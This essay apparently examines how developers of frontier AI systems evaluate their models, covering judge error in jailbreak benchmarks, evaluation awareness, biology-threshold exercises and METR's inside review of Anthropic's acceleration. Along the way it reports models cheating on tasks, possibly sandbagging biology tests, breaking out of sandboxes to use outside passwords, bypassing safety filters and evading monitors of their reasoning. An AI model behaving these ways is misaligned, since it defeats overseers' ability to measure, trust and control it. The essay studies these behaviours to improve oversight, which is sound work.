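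This can happen because the judge's error rates can differ between systems. Suppose half of each system's answers are harmful. For the first system, the judge might catch 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of the safe ones, so it would report a harmful rate of (76% + 16%) ÷ 2, or 46%. For the second, it might catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%, which gives 60%. In an earlier study, judges repeatedly mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behavior but seldom made that mistake with other models. This is a particular danger in system cards because developers often use the same judge to compare a new model with its predecessor.

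The requests may also be a poor sample of what the developer is worried about. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model that helped with the other nine might get a very low safety score even though it behaved reasonably.

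*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also distinguishes rates that measure different things from rates that are inaccurate, and examines how choices like these change the conclusions drawn from a single benchmark. A developer can fix much of the problem by stating the number of attempts and checking the judge separately on each model. The choice of requests is harder to fix because it depends on which harms the developer thinks matter.

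### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A scoring choice can also change how capable a model appears. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

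The estimate is lowest if cheating attempts count as failures, higher if they are left out, and highest if they count as successes. Anyone who applied these three rules to the same transcripts could reproduce all three estimates. But if a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would be well below it on the lowest estimate and well above it on the other two.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A manager who needs honest work should count cheating as failure, because the task didn't get done. Someone asking whether the model could do dangerous research has less reason to count it that way, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly, and finding the shortcut may itself have taken considerable skill. METR didn't regard the June figures as robust, which is sensible because the choice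 of rule changes the result more than twentyfold.

Evaluators also have to choose how to score refusals. In its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted them as successes to get a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. Vals AI, which was testing how well Fable 5 does useful work, counted them as failures in one of its two sets of scores. Each rule suits its purpose, but OpenAI's can make a new model look more capable than the last one just because it refuses more often.

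### When the model recognizes the test

Developers also have to assume that a model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests. Evaluation awareness makes this less likely. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action 2% of the time when it treats a situation as real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 40% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.2%. If its successor recognizes 95% of them, they will measure 0.1%. The successor would look 12 times safer even if it behaved just as badly with customers, and rerunning the tests would show the same apparent improvement.

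All three leading developers reported more evaluation awareness in their models of autumn 2026. OpenAI wrote in its November card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. Thezvi also found it "much higher" than before in Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence on whether it affected the results. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

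"More" and "much higher" don't give readers a rate they could use to correct a score. For the older model, GPT-6 Astra, the news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by looking for places where the model writes that it may be in a test, as Anthropic did with the 5.2 models. This misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that it has, which thezvi says already happened with GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal computations, but outsiders can't access those in closed models.

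During a test, Argon decided not to tamper with a piece of software because, it wrote, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This reason would not apply if Argon thought nobody was studying it, so its behavior may depend on whether it recognizes that it is being tested. But this is only one remark, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined its behavior.

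Mythos 5.2 is a more informative case. Anthropic gave it more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and it could complete most of them only by breaking out. It used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested most often, so some of the improvement might come from recognizing the test. But Opus 5.5, which expressed suspicion less often, did almost as well at 3.3%. This suggests that recognizing the test doesn't explain all of the improvement, unless Opus 5.5 also recognized it without saying so.

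The developers accept that evaluation awareness is a problem, and their main defense is that they don't rely on these tests alone. Anthropic says evaluation awareness makes it harder to predict how the 5.2 models will behave in real use. The company also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of its employees using the models, outside testing and studies of the models' internal workings. OpenAI named evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra and added monitoring whenever customers use the model with tools. Google monitors both Argon's written reasoning and its actions. It avoids training the model on the monitors' findings because that might teach the model to hide its reasoning.

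Transcripts of real work are probably the best of this extra evidence, since real work is less likely to look like a test to the model. They are most useful if the monitors work, but models can sometimes evade them. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has an incentive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

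A model that detects a test of dangerous skills might deliberately do badly. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and some scores fell slightly. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi's best guess is that the model detected the tests and was less inclined to do well.

The results may differ simply because the groups used different tests, since a model can improve at one biological skill without improving at another. OpenAI could investigate by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks and then retesting it. If the copy's scores rose sharply after very little training, the model had probably been holding back. Rerunning the original tests wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

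### The biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), it had to draw a conclusion from this kind of evidence. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold at which a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

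Nobody can safely test this directly, so Anthropic uses other research problems as stand-ins. For Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Mythos 5.2 was tested on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Teams used the model to write reports, which graders scored for feasibility and other qualities.

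thezvi quotes the main results from the card. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports, compared with 8.4 days in the exercise for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

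Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work. A team of bacteriophage experts produced the highest-rated report, which suggests that human expertise still helped, although a single team is weak evidence.

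The feasibility scores are the best support for Anthropic's decision. A plan that scores 3 out of 10 falls short of what a well-funded team would hope to get from a world-leading specialist. But readers would need to know how such a specialist would score in the same 16 hours, because if the specialist scored 4, a score of 3 would be alarming. The teams also reported serious problems with the software and tools around the model, and Anthropic accepts that the model didn't necessarily cause them. The scores might have been higher with better software.

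The estimates of time saved are harder to interpret. A model could save 15 days of reading and calculation without contributing the one idea that a specialist would have had. The estimates also depend heavily on the task. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the June card, reports that teams using Mythos 5 did about 72 working days' work in 16 hours. Anthropic released that model five months before Mythos 5.2, and the lower estimate for Mythos 5.2 more likely reflects different scenarios or graders than a large drop in ability.

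thezvi agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. His complaint is that Anthropic didn't make clear what higher score would have changed its decision. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that does cross the line.

The exercise for Mythos 5.1 shows why a deciding score would have helped. Two of its five teams included plant-disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This could be a sign that the model was replacing specialists, which is what CB-2 is about. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise in this scenario, but put the model below CB-2 because of its weak ideas, poor judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch.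 Anthropic may well be right, since the specialists weren't necessarily world leaders and also had the model's help. But without a rule set beforehand, readers can't tell which results would have counted against its conclusion.

### Expert judgment and fixed scores

Anthropic has deliberately moved away from such rules. Since February 2026, its policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card. This makes sense because no fixed score can anticipate every way a test might mislead, and specialists who watch a model work may notice faults that no benchmark measures. Anthropic's testers found, for instance, that Mythos 5.1 kept proposing the same design however the user asked.

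Old cut-offs also become useless as models improve. On a test of practical virology, human experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. If beating the experts on this test were enough to cross CB-2, Anthropic would have to treat the model as a replacement for world-leading specialists, even though Anthropic's reviewers found that the model made basic mistakes of scale.

One result in the Fable 5.1 card shows why relying on judgment is both appealing and risky. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran a simulated influence campaign and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated, not human. Both are sensible doubts about the test's validity. But Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated,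 so it could have said then that a high score wouldn't be conclusive. If a company raises such doubts only after a worrying score, no result from the test can count against its safety conclusion, though a low score can still support it.

Expert ratings also depend on which experts give them. Only three experts rated the chemistry help that Mythos 5.1 gave. Two thought it comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2 but criticized the reliance on a few experts' subjective ratings. It also estimated that the human participants in an automated RNA design test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with more resources.

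thezvi argues that overall assessments work when a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely when its leaders only want to look safe. He thinks the three leading companies have made reasonable decisions so far, but he objects that none will commit to anything. An outsider can't easily tell the two kinds of company apart from their cards, because both can write that experts considered all the evidence.

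Interpreting a number also takes judgment. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and decided that the model hadn't reached the threshold, which was a doubling due to AI. thezvi disagreed because the interval included 2. The estimate also doesn't establish how much of the speed-up was due to AI. A day after the release, Anthropic stated in a document for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. To prevent arguments like the one over the interval, Anthropic would have had to say in advance what it would do if the number was probably, but not certainly, below 2.

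One compromise is to keep relying on experts and add earlier warnings. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the current thresholds as red lines and placing warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles that hold attackers back. Anthropic has already done something similar by giving Mythos 5.1 expanded biology safeguards without concluding that the model had reached CB-2. These precautions reduce the harm a mistaken judgment could do, but they also make it harder to tell what the threshold is for.

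### Predictions that could turn out wrong

A developer could combine expert judgment with a firm commitment by having its experts write down, before testing, which results would change their minds. For the Mythos 5.2 exercise, they might have written that CB-2 would count as reached if two teams without specialists scored at least 7 out of 10 for feasibility. If a team then scored 8 because of a grading error, the experts could still overrule the result, but they would have to explain why in the card. Readers comparing decisions over time would also have to account for changes to the threshold, such as the updated threshold for novel weapons that Anthropic listed in its August risk report.

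Committing to a safety threshold in advance stops a developer from moving it later, but doesn't show that the threshold is right. Testing that requires comparing the predictions in developers' cards with what happens after release. So far, those predictions are hard to score. When Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "very low" in June 2026, it had not yet discovered its models' break-ins. The break-ins were serious, but they don't contradict the rating, because almost nothing short of a catastrophe could.

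Predictions about smaller and more frequent events would be easier to check. Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model got around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. It could use pre-release tests to predict this rate for its next model, then publish the actual rate after three months of use. If the actual rate were often much higher than predicted, readers would have good reason to distrust the tests, even if repeating them gave the same results.

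Developers could also give probabilities for rarer incidents. Suppose a company makes 20 predictions over several releases, each giving a 5% chance that a specified kind of incident will happen within six months. If the predictions are accurate, about one incident should occur. Assuming the incidents are independent, the chance of four or more is less than 2%, so if that many occurred, the company was probably too optimistic.

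This would work less well for biological weapons. If nobody uses Mythos 5.2 to develop one, the model may be incapable of helping, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. For these risks, developers could instead predict intermediate results, such as how a new group of specialists will rate the model's plans in a later exercise.

The comparison also requires someone to look for incidents, because a company that never searched its records would appear to have made better predictions. Most of the evidence is in logs that only the developer holds, so whoever counts the incidents would need access to those logs.

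## Whether reviewers with inside access can replace public reproduction

Developers already let a few outside reviewers see private records. How far the public can trust their reports depends partly on who pays the reviewers, who chooses their questions and who can remove material from the reports.

### Tests, reviews and investigations

Outsiders can test a model, review a developer's written argument, or investigate the company using its internal data. METR did all three at Anthropic in 2026, under different terms each time.

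Tests are usually the quickest, and developers often quote the results in system cards. For the Mythos 5.2 card, METR tested an early version of the model and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. The passages that thezvi quotes also include results that METR got from Anthropic, such as the model solving most of an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. thezvi suspects that METR didn't get to run many tests of its own. A reader who sees METR's name on the summary could easily mistake Anthropic's results for independent ones.

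In a review, outsiders start from what the developer has written. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that came out after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

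Someone with only a summary of the survey would have struggled to find the missing answer. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and the reviewers say they hadn't considered the important question of whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

For METR, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment argument in the August report under terms that let Anthropic redact or veto their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. A veto still matters when a company appears never to use it, because readers can't tell how many reviews the company has blocked.

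| | Test quoted in a card | Review of an argument | Investigation with internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR on the misalignment argument, October 2026 | METR on the pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 |
| What METR saw | The model, through the API, for ten business days | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks |
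| Who paid | Not Anthropic | Not Anthropic | Not Anthropic, though it supplied free tokens |
| Who chose the questions | METR chose the tasks | Anthropic's own claims set the agenda | METR, within a scope that kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews |
| Who could change the text | Anthropic could edit it, subject to METR's approval | Anthropic could redact or veto it | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

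METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It runs on donations, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but AI companies give it access and tokens. It still has another conflict of interest, because it can't investigate a company that doesn't invite it, and hoping to be invited back gives it a reason to soften its criticism. METR's criticisms of the February report are some evidence that this hasn't stopped it from criticizing companies.

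### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The deepest of these investigations produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If the speedup was substantial, dangerous capabilities could appear with little time to prepare. METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

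METR got most of the data it asked for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a summary that lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, staff numbers, computing power used in training, and spending on AI agents. METR also saw staff surveys and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected and analyzed data, and commented on METR's work. They knew the subject better than almost anyone, but their help meant that METR relied partly on the company it was investigating to assemble the evidence.

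The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. Like the capability score in the Mythos Preview card, it combines many benchmarks, so METR could compare models that had taken different tests. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slopes of two lines:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before then

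METR estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. According to thezvi, a gain of five points roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a task. That can hold only for tasks the model usually fails, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

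The estimate depends on how METR calculated it. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, so that part of its apparent speedup was catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

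METR was less certain overall than the confidence interval implied. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

### A one-time jump or a steeper line

Anthropic let METR publish the AECI graph, so outsiders could challenge it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains how the philosopher Toby Ord did so. Anthropic trained Mythos with much more computing power than its earlier models, and a bigger training run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

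Suppose, using the figures from the graph, that Anthropic's scores rose by 29 points in a year, compared with 15 the year before. If all 29 points came from steady progress, the ratio would be 1.9. If 8 of them came from one unusually large training run and only 21 from steady progress, the ratio would be 1.4. A reader who expected the next year to be like the last would make quite different predictions in the two cases.

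dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph with different trend lines, and found that a jump at Mythos fitted the data well if the line also became 1.63 times as steep afterwards. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope. Its best evidence came from three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. A graph of only the public models would have made it easier to believe in a single jump at Mythos.

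The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to use public data to check METR's comparison with other companies. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced. The graph let outsiders question METR's study and try their own analysis, which is what critics want from system cards. But they could do this for only part of METR's case. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR hadn't relied mainly on the scores, which were just the part Anthropic hadn't redacted.

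### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and METR thought AI's share had grown since.

Some of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected these figures from interviews and informal Slack polls, and warned that self-reports were hard to interpret.

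A 12-fold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress can both be true. Suppose AI makes half the work in a research project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole project would then be faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 12) = 1.8

The half that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, soon takes most of the time. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them.

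METR's researchers disagree about how to interpret such evidence. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, based on Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as before and that the code is no more verbose. Kwa says that the estimate is a personal opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

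The public can't see most of the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. The redactions cover most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It admitted that the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR therefore wrote on X that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

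METR found no convincing sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would slow Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it warned that it might have missed something. An outside expert on computing might have found a mistake, but couldn't look for one using only the public version.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

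Anthropic intends its threshold of a doubling due to AI as an early warning, and updated it in August. According to Rodriguez, by the time the company reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

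The difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing in an estimate this uncertain. Anthropic had a reason to choose "not yet", since it suspected its estimate was too high, but its public wording hid how close the decision was. METR could find this because it had both versions, whereas repeating benchmarks through the API would never have revealed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come before the danger does. Crossing the threshold would mean that Anthropic already needed its stronger precautions. METR also wrote, as ETV Bharat reports, that the public risk report "overall understates the level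 of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic faced the same question when it released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, four days after METR published. It estimated 1.88 in the system card and again placed itself below the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic recalculated the figure 100 times and got 2 or more in 32 of them, which strengthens his objection to that decision. Anthropic also dropped its earlier explanation of a one-time jump because a steeper line now fitted its scores better.

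| Speed-up | How it was calculated | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | From a leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | METR |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | From Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 | METR |
| 1.4 | With other developers' models included | METR |
| About 1.4 | After allowing for a one-time jump at Mythos | Ord |
| 1.63 | With a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards | dprkay |
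| 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | For the Mythos 5.2 card | Anthropic |

METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to Anthropic's 1.88, but the two aren't independent because both come from Anthropic's own benchmark scores. METR came closer to reproducing the calculation than to replicating the finding. If the scores exaggerate recent progress, both estimates will be too high.

They also measure the total speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold concerns only the part due to AI. METR's central figures imply that progress was 90% faster and that AI caused about 80% of this increase. Multiplying these suggests that AI alone made progress about 72% faster, a factor of roughly 1.7, which is below the threshold of two. With the same 80% share, AI's part would reach two if the total were about 2.25. That is well within METR's range, so the figures are consistent with Anthropic having crossed the threshold but don't establish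 that it did. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed it.

The next day, Anthropic told investors in an update to its public share-offering filing that it had met the threshold. In a passage quoted by thezvi, it explains that it based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. This doesn't strictly contradict the card, because the policy also covers expected acceleration. But someone who read only the card would have gotten the opposite impression of the company's position. Anthropic may have been more cautious in the filing because share-offering documents carry stricter liability.

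thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below the threshold, because METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. This is weak evidence, since developers change models before release for many reasons. A reviewer with access to the training records and the discussions around them could investigate the suspicion, but a customer couldn't. Reviewers could also check whether Anthropic has taken the precautions it promised. Rodriguez reports that so far it has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

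### The argument over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on X the day METR published. He is the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides whether it has crossed a threshold. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis.

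Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without its evidence. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions, but thinks they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report. He wants Congress to demand the full version and favors Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. If members of Congress kept the evidence confidential, they could question it without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

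McCandlish's argument is strongest for details of method. If one training technique had produced most of the gains, naming it would help every competitor. The argument is weaker for evidence about how fast Anthropic is progressing. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of those estimates might have revealed where the gains came from, but others might have made the dispute about the threshold easier to settle without revealing that.

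Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A redaction that protects the public from a faster race also protects Anthropic's lead, so readers can't tell which reason mattered more. This was awkward because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares later that month. A second reviewer who had no part in writing the report could read the redacted passages and publish how many would help others build dangerous models and how many were only commercially sensitive. Readers would then have some idea of how much of the redacted material had to be hidden for safety.

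### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Readers need a way to compare how deeply outside reviewers have examined a system. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels, they see more of the company's private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The proposal recommends the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

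METR's investigation probably belongs in the lower half of this scale. It went much further than ten days of API access, because METR interviewed staff and compared private figures with public claims. But it ended after 11 weeks, and Anthropic's employees helped to gather the data. METR found no sign that they had deceived it, but hadn't designed the study to withstand deception.

Embedded evaluators could bring such work closer to the higher levels. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun discussions with others, including Hugging Face. McCandlish says METR's study of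 the speed-up began earlier and was separate from this program.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture meets that standard less clearly than METR, because it also partners with Anthropic to sell services that use Claude. Readers should know about the partnership, even though it doesn't make Accenture's findings wrong, and reports that follow the *Audit Cards* format would disclose it.

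An embedded team could also notice things that a visiting team would miss. An evaluator who was already reading Anthropic's test logs might have found the three break-ins by its models sooner, or at least asked why nobody was looking. But evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this danger, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

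In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. The value of that support will depend on whom OpenAI admits and whether those evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes. In the White House accord signed that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

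Legislators have been slower to require audits than to require disclosure. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53, which replaced it, only makes large developers report how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company can comply by reporting that it used none. Companies that follow the EU's stricter Code of Practice must generally have independent outside evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

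Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also collect complaints about them. A register would help customers check an auditor's record for misconduct, but it wouldn't give the auditor any new right to see a developer's records. At Anthropic, the terms of access mattered more than METR's credentials.

### Proving which model was tested

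An auditor could do excellent work but test a different model from the one customers get. Anthropic disclosed that the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR had differed from the one customers got, but a technical check could reveal such differences without relying on the company's word.

The simplest method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the model's weights would almost certainly change the hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer could safely print it in a system card. An auditor with access to the weights could calculate the hash of the tested model and compare it with the one in the card.

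Customers would still need to know that the same file was answering their questions. Some chips can measure the software and data loaded on a server and sign a statement about them with a secret key built into the chip. A server could include the hash of the weights in this statement, and a customer's software could check it against the card. This moves some of the trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer and works only if the chip's security holds.

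Matching weights don't mean that customers get the same system, because a company can change the filters without changing the weights. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so a hash of the weights couldn't distinguish them. Fable 5.2 also passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A useful proof would therefore have to cover the filters, the fixed instructions and the rules for switching between models. A company may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but leaves most answers almost the same.

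Software developers solved part of a similar problem with reproducible builds. A programmer publishes a program's human-readable code, which anyone can convert into the file that computers run. If the process is reproducible, everyone who does this gets exactly the same file. If a company added hidden code to the version it distributed, the first outsider to compare the files would detect the change.

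Nobody could check Mythos 5.2 by retraining it. Retraining would cost an enormous amount and require Anthropic's private data, and small differences in how chips do the calculations could still produce different weights. But a developer could make its harness and grading programs reproducible, so that an auditor could build them from the code and confirm that they match the programs that produced the card's scores. This would catch an altered grading program, but it wouldn't show whether the test measured the right danger.

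### Two teams with the same access

Nobody has yet shown that inside reviewers can reliably replace public reproduction. METR's investigation was more informative than any outside test, and METR reported conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic. But the public has only METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. If METR misunderstood something important, an outsider would have trouble finding the mistake. METR also might not have noticed if Anthropic had withheld a crucial record without saying so.

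The best way to find out would be to give two independent teams the same access to the same company. The teams should have different funders and, ideally, different expectations. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so a second team might include people who did. Each team would choose its own questions, request its own records and interview the same employees separately.

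Before seeing each other's work, both teams would write down how much progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, what might slow it down, and whether the company had crossed its threshold. They would also need to agree beforehand whether the threshold counts all the acceleration or only AI's part. Otherwise they could agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. The company could redact the evidence, but it would have to let both teams publish their answers in full.

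Suppose one team estimated an acceleration of 1.9 and the other 1.8, and both attributed most of it to AI. Readers still couldn't see the evidence, but they would know that the conclusion didn't depend on one team's judgment. If the second team instead estimated 1.2, readers would learn that inside access had not been enough to settle the question, and that they should have been more cautious about the first report. The teams could agree once by chance, so they would need to repeat the comparison at other companies.

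Two teams could also agree because both relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores and those scores contained an error. At least one team should therefore run its own tests on the same checkpoints. To test whether reviewers notice missing evidence, someone both sides trust could have the company withhold one important record from each team at first. If neither team asked for it, the public would have less reason to believe that reviewers could catch a company hiding something.

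Adding a second team as large as METR's would take about 27 person-weeks of work, a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. The greater drawback would be that another group would see Anthropic's secrets.
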